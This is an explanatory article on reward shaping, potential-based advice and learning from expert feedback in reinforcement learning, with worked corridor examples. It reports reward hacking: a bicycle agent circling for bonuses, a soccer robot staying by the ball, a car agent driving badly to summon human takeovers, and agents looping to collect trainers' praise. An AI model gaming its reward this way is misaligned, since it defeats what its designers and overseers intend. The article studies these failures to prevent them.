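# Reward shaping and proxy value functions learned from limited expert feedback, and how they mislead an agent

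## Rewards, values and expert feedback: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go, drive simulated cars and control fusion plasmas, and companies use it to tune language models. Someone has to write down how the reward is calculated, and for many tasks nobody can. A passenger can recognise a comfortable drive without being able to give a formula for one, and the same is true of a helpful answer from a chatbot. Designers therefore turn to an expert, usually a person but in some experiments an already trained program, and use the expert's reactions in place of a formula.

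An agent may take a million actions in training, but an expert can judge, correct or demonstrate only a small part of them. Reward shaping and proxy value functions are two ways to get more use out of this limited feedback. Reward shaping adds extra reward to guide the agent towards behaviour that the designer or expert thinks useful. A proxy value function is an estimate of how good each action is, learned from expert feedback and used in place of the true value function. Both methods give the agent a number for every situation it meets, including situations the expert never saw. The agent maximises that number rather than the true objective, which is what the expert or designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down as a reward.

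### States, rewards and values

At every step the agent is in some state (the position and speed of a car, say, or the text written so far) and picks an action. Its policy is the rule, possibly a random one, by which it picks. The action brings a reward and a new state. The return is the sum of all rewards from that point on, in which each further step of delay multiplies the reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

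return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

For example, an agent might start in cell 1 of a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4. It can move left or right, but if it moves left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays there. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that moves straight to cell 4 receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return from cell 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. Its return is 0.9 from cell 2 and 1 from cell 3.

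Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. The state value V is the expected return from a state if the agent follows its policy. The state-action value Q is the expected return from taking a given action in that state and following the policy afterwards. The advantage is Q minus V, or how much better the action is than the policy's average action there. For the policy that always moves right, the corridor has these values:

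| Cell | V | Q of moving right | Q of moving left | Advantage of moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | −0.081 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

Murphy varies the discount factor in a very similar row of cells, and only a factor between 0 and 1 favours the short path. At 0, only the last step before the goal has any value, so the agent has no guidance further back. At 1, every action in every cell is worth the same, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so it again has no guidance.

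### Bootstrapping, and the actor that follows a critic

Working out that table took a map of the corridor. An agent without a map has to estimate values from experience. It could wait for each episode to end and average the returns, but such averages are noisy and are available only for tasks that end. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after every single step instead:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

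Here s′ is the next state and η is the learning rate. The update rests on the Bellman equation, which holds that the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Because the target r + γ V(s′) itself contains an estimate, the procedure goes by the name of bootstrapping. Q-learning does the same for state-action values and puts the best available action in the next state into the target:

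Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose all values in the corridor start at zero, the learning rate is 1 and the agent walks right. In the first episode, only the value of cell 3 changes, to 1. In the second, cell 2 rises to 0.9, and in the third, cell 1 rises to 0.81. The effect of the single reward at the exit thus spreads back to the start, one cell per episode. Errors spread the same way, so if a programmer mistakenly fixed the value of cell 3 at 2, cells 2 and 1 would settle at 1.8 and 1.62.

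With two possible moves, the agent can compare their Q values. A steering angle has infinitely many settings, so many systems train two networks, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sets out a form in which the temporal-difference error, the bracketed term of the first update above, adjusts both networks. A positive error makes the actor more likely to repeat the action, and a negative error makes it less likely. This works because the error estimates the advantage, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. In the corridor, with a correct critic, a step left from cell 2 produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, the same figure as in the table. Instead of using the error, another common design adjusts the actor's output in the direction that increases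 the critic's Q value, so the actor never receives a reward and learns only through the critic.

### Five forms of expert feedback

Experts can give an agent feedback in many ways. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies feedback along nine dimensions. Five forms matter most for shaping and proxy values: demonstrations, takeovers, praise and blame, comparisons, and labels on single steps.

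In a **demonstration**, the expert performs the whole task while the system records states and actions. This requires unbroken concentration and the ability to do the task; nobody can demonstrate the exact torque at each joint of a six-legged robot. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), learning methods generally assume that the demonstration is optimal by the expert's own internal standard. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) doubt this in *Asking Smarter Questions*. People can attend to only so much at once, and someone guiding a robot arm with a knife across a kitchen may keep it well clear of the stove but not consistently clear of bystanders. The recording is then misleading about whatever the expert neglected. It also contains no information about actions the expert didn't take. If the expert takes three steps to the right in the corridor, the agent can't tell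 whether a step to the left would waste time or drop it through a trapdoor.

In a takeover, the agent acts while the expert watches, ready to seize the controls. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, trained a simulated car this way, and the human drove for 14,600 of the 40,000 training steps. The method needs a supervisor who stays attentive throughout. Trainers found jittery agents so tiring to correct that the researchers removed the randomness from the agent's steering. (In a correction, which is a milder intervention, the expert pushes a robot arm into place or names a better action.) A takeover pairs a bad action with a better one, but it doesn't show how bad the first one was or where it would have led, because the car never carried it out. Steps without a takeover are even harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues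 treat them as matching the human's preferences, and Metz and colleagues likewise describe non-engagement as possible silent agreement, but the supervisor could equally have looked away.

A trainer can give **praise or blame** with a button press, a word or a gesture, which scores the agent's latest action, often as just +1 or −1. Few signals are easier to give or to program. But blame doesn't show the agent what would have been good, so it must keep trying alternatives until the trainer approves one. Najar and Chetouani also report that trainers who can give only this kind of feedback use it to indicate what the agent should do next, while the algorithm treats it as an evaluation of what the agent has just done.

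In a **comparison**, the expert looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. People tend to be better at choosing between two answers than at writing one, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls demonstrations at the scale of a commercial chatbot "prohibitively expensive". For robots, Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered comparison queries with 12 others who guided an arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference too small to be significant in groups of that size, so comparisons seem to save mostly physical effort. They can also be slow and confusing. In a user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Biyik, Losey and colleagues, 2020), the system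 took about 45 seconds to generate each query, and one participant found it hard to work out what the queries were asking. For language models, the examples should come from the model in training, so collection has to continue as the model changes, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts among the main challenges. A choice between two episodes also does not show which moment decided it, how wide the gap was, or whether either episode was any good.

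**Step labels** are an expert's marks on each step of a sequence, such as each line of a worked solution in mathematics. They show where the errors are, but somebody has to read every line, and in specialised fields such as programming that person must be a specialist. Marking a step as correct also does not measure how useful it is. A line of algebra can be valid without helping to solve the problem, just as a step left in the corridor is legal but does not help the agent.

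### Why feedback has to spread

An expert could quickly label every move in a four-cell corridor. But a car on a busy road is hardly ever in exactly the same state twice, so a system that used each label only in the state where the expert gave it would almost never have a label to use.

A label affects the estimates for other states in two ways. A neural network tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so a label on one bend in the road affects the estimates for other bends like it. Bootstrapping also carries a label's value back to earlier states. If the expert assigns the value 1 to moving right in cell 3 and labels nothing else, Q-learning without any reward fills in the true values of 0.9 for moving right in cell 2 and 0.81 for moving right in cell 1.

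Spreading values through temporal-difference learning can account for most of an agent's success on real tasks. The cars that Peng and colleagues trained reached their destination in 85.7% of test episodes. When the researchers switched off the temporal-difference part and kept only the direct labels, the figure fell to 22.0%, although the human had driven for nearly as many steps. The lower figure appears to come from a single run, but the gap is large. *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (2024) first fits the agent to a labeller's corrections, then generalises the improved values in a separate "propagation-phase".

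### Four places where feedback can enter

Najar and Chetouani sort methods by where the expert's signal enters the learning process: the reward, the value function, the choice of action or the policy. The same signal has a different effect at each point. Suppose the expert says "good", which counts as +1, when the agent moves right from cell 2.

Adding the praise to the reward raises the reward for that step from 0 to 1. For an agent that always moves right, the value of cell 2 becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and bootstrapping raises the value of cell 1 to 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. Extra reward can also change which policy is best, unless it is potential-based, meaning that the bonus equals the discounted change in some function of the state.

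Adding the same +1 to the value function raises the Q value of moving right in cell 2 from 0.9 to 1.9, while cell 1 stays at 0.81 until a later update passes the change on. The two quantities have different units, because a Q value reflects how far away the goal is, through discounting, whereas "good" is a judgment of one action. Najar and Chetouani warn that mixing them may prevent learning from converging.

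Feedback can also affect only the agent's choice of action. The expert picks an action or narrows the options, and the agent follows. No stored value or policy changes at that moment, and the agent learns only from what happens next. Every expert takeover acts this way at first, even if the method later uses it in other ways.

Finally, the agent can use the feedback to update its policy directly. The expert's score replaces the temporal-difference error in the actor's learning rule, so "good" raises the probability of moving right in cell 2 without using a value function. Najar and Chetouani conclude from three comparisons published between 2012 and 2015 that methods of this kind perform better overall.

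### The agent optimises the parts nobody checked

Spreading gives the agent values where the expert gave none, and an agent that maximises will seek out the highest of them, whatever produced it. Suppose the expert has correctly labelled moving right in cells 2 and 3 with 0.9 and 1, but has never commented on moving left. The network still outputs a value for moving left in cell 1, which happens to be 1.2. Moving left from cell 2 then appears to have a discounted value of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, which is higher than the 0.9 for moving right. The agent therefore moves left from cell 2, even though the expert's label there was correct, and then pushes against the wall in cell 1.

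Practice can correct this kind of inflated value, called an overestimation. With a learning rate of 1, each push against the wall multiplies the false value by 0.9, so the agent soon heads for the exit. But an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings never pushes against the wall, so its error remains.

More training doesn't help when the proxy reward itself is wrong. Peng and colleagues tried the obvious scheme of giving their agent +1 for every step under human control. They could not give a matching −1 to the actions the human had replaced, because nobody knew what state those actions would have led to. The policy learned nothing, however much the human helped. They attribute this to the agent being able to get the most reward by driving badly, since that brought the human back to the controls and every step of the rescue earned +1.

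## Bonus rewards that trap a learner, and the theorem that prevents it (from the 1990s)

In psychology, shaping means rewarding an animal for behaviour that leads towards the behaviour the trainer wants. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes how B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by rewarding every movement towards it, because the rat might otherwise have taken a very long time to push it by chance. A reinforcement learning agent has the same problem when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. In the 1990s programmers gave such agents bonuses along the way, and some agents learned to collect the bonuses without ever finishing the task.

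In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a bonus for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, collecting the bonus on the half of each circle that approached the goal and losing nothing on the other half. Riding in circles of a certain size is also physically very stable, which probably contributed to the behaviour.

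Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a second case in 1999. The designers of a soccer-playing robot rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as it could.

### A bonus of 0.5 in the corridor

The four-cell corridor of the previous section is enough to reproduce the bicycle's circles. Entering cell 4 still brings a reward of 1, but every step to the right now brings a bonus of 0.5, and a step to the left costs nothing. An agent that walks straight from cell 1 to the exit earns

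0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × (1 + 0.5) = 2.165

An agent that shuttles between cells 1 and 2 for ever earns 0.5 on every second step. Two steps of discounting separate one bonus from the next, so each counts for 0.81 of the one before, and the total is

0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63

Shuttling is therefore worth more than leaving, even in cell 3, next to the exit. Stepping right from there earns 1.5 and ends the episode, while turning back to shuttle is worth 0.9 × 2.63 = 2.37.

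With a bonus below about 0.27, walking to the exit is again the best policy here. But that limit depends on the reward at the exit and on the discount factor, and it drops to about 0.02 with a discount factor of 0.99. Without discounting, a bigger reward at the goal doesn't help either. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the bicycle a reward of 100 at the goal, a penalty of 1 per step and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then give a net reward of 1, so enough repetitions will exceed any reward at the goal. A human trainer who praises good steps and overlooks bad ones creates the same problem.

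### The potential theorem

The remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 starts from a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. One can think of it as the height of each point on a hillside. The bonus for a step is the discounted change in height:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonus F rewards an agent for moving to a state with higher potential and penalizes it for moving to one with lower potential. An agent that walks in a loop returns to the potential where it began, so it can't keep gaining bonus by circling. The theorem states that adding F to the reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged in any environment and for any potential, subject to a condition on how episodes end.

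The proof needs only addition. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and drops out. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result for an episode of N steps:

shaped return = true return + γᴺ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

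The last term is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, so it can't change which policy is best. The middle term is zero if the final state has zero potential. In a task that never ends, it approaches zero as N grows, provided Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. The shaped return is then the true return minus the same constant for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is also nearly optimal without it, as Klassen points out.

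In the corridor, potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0 for cells 1 to 4 express roughly the same advice as the old bonus. They produce these payments:

| Step | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 3 to 4 (exit) | 0.5 | −1 |

A round trip between cells 1 and 2 now earns 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, so repeating it forever also earns 0. The walk to the exit earns 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × (1 − 1) = 0.81, the true return. Subtracting 1 on the last step cancels, after discounting, the bonuses the agent received on the way. In cell 3, exiting is still better than turning back by 0.19, the same margin as without any bonus.

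Some potentials speed up learning more than others. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended approximating V*, the state value under the best policy. If Φ equals V* exactly, the corridor's potentials are 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. Every correct step then gives a total reward of 0, and a step left from cell 2 gives its advantage, −0.171, so the agent can tell from the immediate reward alone whether it has made a mistake. Anyone who knew V* would not need to train an agent to find it, so in practice designers use rough estimates. In their 1999 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell used a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, and they estimated the value of a cell as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. A good potential is therefore a kind of proxy value function, but errors in it don't change which policy is best.

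Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that for any other kind of bonus there is some environment, with some true reward, in which the bonus changes the best policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that this makes the form necessary for a designer who knows nothing about which actions lead to which states. A designer who has measured the corridor can safely use a bonus of 0.2 for each step right, even though it does not take this form. The designers of the bicycle's reward had no such measurements, but a bonus based on a potential would have been safe without them.

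### Where an episode ends

The potential of the final state needs care, because different policies can end in different states. Grześ gives an example with two exits. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the first exit gives a shaped reward of 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, these rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the exit with no true reward. It makes the same choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

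Giving the final state a potential of zero solves this, because the last step then takes back whatever bonus the agent has accumulated. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it. Cancelling the bonus on the last step, which Grześ had once proposed, doesn't solve the problem. The sum of the bonuses then stops one state earlier, and the states just before the two exits can also have different potentials.

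When an episode runs out of time, the right potential at the cutoff depends on how the learner handles the time limit. If the learner treats the limit as a real ending, after which nothing has any value, the potential must be zero. If it bootstraps from the estimated value of the last state, as though the task continued, the potential should stay as it is.

Designers still use the theorem. In *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (September 2026), Syarubany, Jang and colleagues taught a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk and perform seven kicks. Much of its reward came from imitating recordings of human kicks. That reward falls almost to zero when the robot is far from the recorded pose, so it offers little guidance just as the robot starts to topple. A flat reward for staying upright doesn't help either, because it is the same for every action. The team therefore added a potential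 between 0 and 1 that combines how well the robot's feet are placed to catch its weight with how far its body is from falling height. They argue that they can make this bonus as strong as they like, whereas every other weight in their reward trades stability against the quality of the kick.

The final controller stayed upright in 99.4% of simulated kicks on average, and the real robot fell in one of 122 shooting trials. Its aim was much worse, with 15.4% of simulated shots passing within half a metre of a target five metres away. The balance bonus's contribution to these results is unknown, because Syarubany and colleagues measured the effect of removing several other parts of the design but not the bonus.

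Their argument for a strong bonus also has conditions. The γ in F must match the discount factor with which the agent learns, or the intermediate potentials in the sum no longer cancel. If the corridor's programmer leaves γ out of F and makes the potentials ten times larger, at 0, 5, 10 and 0, shuttling between cells 1 and 2 is again worth 2.63, while walking to the exit is worth only 2.21. The soccer robot uses different discount factors for walking and kicking, so its designers have to keep track of which one applies. The balance bonus also switches off when the robot goes back to walking. Unless the potential is zero at that switch, a reward for being well balanced at the end of the kick remains in the sum. The theorem doesn't cover this extra reward, though it would probably help in this case.

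Most of the robot's other bonuses, such as those for being close to the ball, are not potential-based and can still trap it. The team had to cut the reward for staying upright to a tenth of its value until the robot touched the ball, because otherwise it could have earned a lot of reward by standing still.

### What the guarantee costs

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based bonuses, which can't change the best policy, do no more in Q-learning than higher initial Q values would. The proof compares two agents that go through the same experiences. The first receives the bonuses. The second receives none, but its Q values start higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Wiewiora showed by induction that each update changes both agents' Q values by the same amount.

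One step in the corridor shows why. With potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 0 and a learning rate of 1, both agents move right from cell 2 to cell 3. The first agent's Q values all start at zero, so its update is only the bonus of 0.4. The second starts with a Q value of 0.5 for both actions in cell 2 and 1 for both actions in cell 3, so its update is also 0.4 (0.9 × 1 − 0.5). From then on, the two sets of Q values differ only by the potential, which is the same for all actions within a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing Q values within a state behaves the same either way. This covers the greedy policy and the common ways of adding random exploration to it.

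So a potential is a first guess at the values, which experience then overwrites. A bad guess can still slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to find a goal: when the initial values are too low, the time to reach the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When the values are too high and actions always have the same effect, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose values experience hasn't yet lowered. Some algorithms depend on high initial values, and Grześ notes that for them the potential should not be lower than the true value in any state. The corridor's potentials for the first two cells, 0 and 0.5, are too low for these algorithms, since the true values are 0.81 and 0.9. For a small table of states, Wiewiora advises setting the initial values directly and skipping the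 bonuses. Shaping may still be worthwhile when the states are continuous and can't be listed in a table.

Many modern systems use policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. After an episode, the agent makes each action it took more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. The shaping terms again form a telescoping sum, so they lower the return that follows a visit to state s by Φ(s), whichever action the agent chose there. On average, the effects on the different actions cancel.

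Suppose the agent in cell 2 moves left or right with equal probability and walks straight to the exit afterwards. The true returns are 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left. For a standard softmax policy, the update to the agent's preference for moving right is half the return after a step right, and minus half the return after a step left. This gives the following updates:

| Potential of cell 2 | Update after moving right | Update after moving left | Average |
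|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 0.45 | −0.36 | 0.043 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| −10 | 5.45 | −5.36 | 0.043 |

All three potentials give the learner the same signal on average. A potential close to the true value removes nearly all the noise from that signal, while a poor one adds so much noise that the signal is hard to detect.

Potential-based advice can therefore speed learning up or slow it down, but it can't correct a wrong reward. If a programmer had put the corridor's reward at the wrong end, no potential would make the agent learn, in the long run, to walk the other way. In reward-free learning, where the environment gives no reward, every policy has the same shaped return, −Φ(s₀), so shaping can't favor one policy over another in the long run. The theorem protects a true objective only if someone has already written it down as a reward, and many designers who turn to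 an expert don't have such a reward.

### Turning an expert's advice into a potential

Potentials describe states, but experts mostly give advice about actions. An expert might tell an agent to push a cart in the direction in which the pole on top of it is leaning. Najar and Chetouani call this general advice, because the expert can give it once, before training starts. In 2003 Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the theorem to such cases by attaching a potential to each pair of a state and an action:

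F = γ Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum telescopes as before, but the leftover first term, −Φ(s, a), now depends on the action. The agent has to correct for it by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is the value it learned with the bonus.

Expressing advice as potentials is still awkward. Harutyunyan and colleagues imagine an expert who approves of the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second, the bonus for that step is 1 − 1 = 0, or slightly negative with discounting, so the reward no longer reflects the expert's approval. The expert would rather specify the bonus directly and let the machine work out the potentials.

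Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, does that. The expert supplies any bonus function, here R_adv. While the agent learns its task, it also learns Φ as a second value function, by bootstrapping, with the expert's bonus turned negative:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R_adv(s, a) + γ Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

Here β is a learning rate. Once Φ has converged, the bracket averages zero, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R_adv(s, a) on average. The left side is the shaping bonus, so the agent receives the bonus the expert asked for, in the form of a potential. Earlier work had shown that a potential may change during training without harm. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that if Φ starts at zero, no correction is needed and the agent can follow its learned Q values.

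The first test used a grid of 20 × 20 cells, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and an expert who rewarded every move right or down. An agent given this bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes as it discovered a loop and stopped heading for the goal. With the new method, the agent learned much faster than one without advice. The second test was balancing a pole on a cart, where the expert rewarded pushes in the direction of the lean. With the new method, the agent balanced the pole reliably after 30 episodes and did better than with any of four alternatives. The direct bonus did less damage there because the task is to keep going for as long as possible, so looping does no harm.

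The guarantee can't hold if the shaping bonus ends up equal to the expert's bonus, because the agent is then training on the true reward plus the expert's bonus, the same arrangement that trapped the bicycle agent. In the grid experiment, Φ may simply not have settled within 100 episodes.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the 2015 proof. The proof sums the bonuses from the start of training, when Φ is zero, so no term is left over. But the agent also makes choices later in training, and a sum that begins at time t leaves −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t is the potential at that time. By then Φ reflects a great deal of advice. The learned Q values are the true ones minus the current Φ, so an agent that follows them pursues the expert's bonus as well as the task.

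The original experiments couldn't expose this because they used good advice. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, tested the 2015 method on a 2 × 2 grid with an expert who gave a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. The method never settled on the best policy, even when they increased the agent's initial exploration from 10% to 50%.

The formula is easy to correct by adding the current Φ to the agent's Q values whenever it chooses an action. The corrected agent found the best policy despite the bad expert. But when the researchers replaced the bad expert with a good one, they were surprised that the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

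The problem appears with the first piece of praise. Suppose every value starts at zero, β is 0.1, and the expert gives the agent's move a reward of 1. The shaping bonus for that move is zero because both potentials used to compute it are still zero. Φ for the move then drops to −0.1. When the agent next visits that state, the corrected rule adds −0.1 to the praised move and 0 to every move the agent has not yet tried. The correction stays ahead of the bonus it is meant to cancel, so praise makes the agent avoid the move.

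### Fading the advice out

After this, Behboudian and colleagues gave up on changing the reward. In their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its Q values from the true reward alone. It learns Φ from the expert's advice as before, with the sign reversed, so that −Φ is the long-run value of following the advice. The two meet only when the agent picks an action, which is the one with the highest

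Q(s, a) − ξ Φ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent learns without advice, and it will find the best policy if an ordinary learner would. Because the advice is never added to the reward or the Q values, they need no correction afterwards.

The constant C sets how long the expert's advice can change the agent's actions. Suppose the Q values in the corridor are already correct, but a bad expert has given an advice value of 1 to moving left from cell 2 and 0 to moving right. Left then scores 0.729 + ξ and right scores 0.9, so the agent follows the bad advice as long as ξ is above 0.171. This lasts for the first five episodes if C is 5, and for the first 42 if C is 50.

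On the 2 × 2 grid, PIES found the best policy with the bad expert and learned slightly faster with the good one. The gain was small because the task takes only a few episodes to learn anyway. With good advice on the 20 × 20 grid and the cart and pole, PIES learned faster than both an agent without advice and the corrected version of the 2015 method. These results are averages over 50 runs for the grid and 30 for the cart and pole, which is solid for problems of this size.

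The bad-expert result depends on a choice that would be hard to make in practice. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values of C and reported the best for each expert, which was 5 for the bad one and 50 for the good one. They say they set the speed of the fade according to the quality of the advice, but someone with a new expert doesn't know that quality in advance, and a cautious C would lose much of the benefit of a good expert. They also didn't test a bad expert on the two larger tasks. The settings that worked best with good advice there were 100 or 200 episodes, and that much bad guidance could waste a lot of training time. Gupta and colleagues instead let the system learn how much weight to give the designer's bonus.

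Both methods need the true reward because they use it to judge the advice. PIES can recover from a bad expert's advice only because its Q values keep being updated from the environment's reward while the advice fades. Without that reward, the Q values would stay at their initial values, and the agent would have nothing to guide its actions once ξ reached zero.

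## Learning from a trainer's praise and blame (from 2009)

When an agent has no predefined reward function, a trainer's praise and blame may be its only guidance. The agent's designer then has to decide what the trainer's "good" measures, because the same feedback can produce quite different behaviour depending on how it is interpreted.

Praise could be a reward, which the agent should collect as often as it can. The trainer could then praise only arrival at the goal and leave the agent to find the route, perhaps a better one than the trainer knows. Praise could also be a value, in which case the trainer has already considered where the action leads, and the agent only has to pick the action with the highest score. If praise is an advantage, it measures how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour, which would explain why people stop praising a habit once the learner has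 it. Finally, praise may be evidence that the action was right, rather than a quantity, and the trainer who gives it sometimes makes mistakes.

### TAMER: predict the trainer's signal, then act on it

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal h the trainer will give for action a in state s. After each signal it corrects the prediction:

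Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + η [ h − Ĥ(s, a) ]

This is ordinary regression without bootstrapping, because the bracket contains no estimate of the next state's value. The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ. A few minutes of training may be too short to get the size of the predictions right, but the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly. It makes no update when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

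Knox and Stone argue that the agent doesn't need to look ahead because the trainer has already done so. When a reward comes at the end of a game, the agent has to work out which of its many moves earned it. An attentive trainer can judge a move within a second or so, with its long-term effects in mind. The agent also doesn't need to explore at random if the trainer knows which actions are good. Repeated blame lowers the agent's prediction for a bad action until another action looks better, and the agent tries that one.

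Reaction time complicates the regression. In one test task, a simulated car had to rock back and forth between two hills to climb one of them, choosing an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press came 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the behaviour it referred to, with every delay in that range equally likely. A step entirely within that range therefore received 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%, of the credit.

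Nineteen people trained the car and nine trained an agent to play Tetris, using one key for praise and one for blame. The Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. The best programs that learned without a human trainer cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games and had learned almost nothing in the first hundred. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. TAMER learned quickly, but the trainer's feedback limited how well its agents could perform.

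That limit can still be higher than the trainer's own skill. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the simple regression with a deep neural network that could take a video-game screen as input. In Atari bowling, several deep reinforcement learning methods scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training. People using Deep TAMER trained agents that beat those scores within minutes and ended up bowling better than people did.

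### Why looking ahead went wrong

In 2009, Knox and Stone said that an agent learning from a trainer's feedback did not need to consider future rewards. Their later study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), showed that considering them can severely harm the agent's performance.

Suppose a trainer in the corridor gives 1 for every step right and −0.5 for every step left. The environment gives no reward, and the agent treats the trainer's signals as rewards with a discount factor of 0.9. Walking from cell 1 to the exit earns

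1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

Shuttling between cells 1 and 2 for ever earns

(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.81) = 2.895

The agent can do even better by walking to cell 3 and then moving back and forth between cells 3 and 2, which is worth 3.605. It therefore never exits, even though cell 3 is one step from the exit. With a discount factor of 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards in each cell, 1 and −0.5, and walks straight to the exit.

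Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. This trainer's agent leaves the corridor if the discount factor is below about 0.82. At a discount factor of 0.9, blame would have to be at least 0.71 for leaving to be the best policy, and at 0.99 it would have to be about 0.97, almost as strong as the praise.

Knox and Stone reviewed the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents and found that 45 had given more praise than blame, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than blame.

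The researchers tested how a far-sighted agent would respond to such feedback by using the functions learned from the 19 car trainers as rewards at different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task.

These trainers had taught agents that didn't look ahead, and might have adjusted their feedback accordingly. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained a simulated robot to find its way through a grid of 30 cells, using one of five discount factors. Success again fell as the factor rose, and 35 of the 42 learned reward functions contained a positive circuit. The trainers adapted somewhat: at 0.99 and above, most gave more blame than praise, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked. But half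 of the people who gave mostly blame still created a positive circuit. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the difference between the lowest and highest discount factors was far too large to be due to chance.

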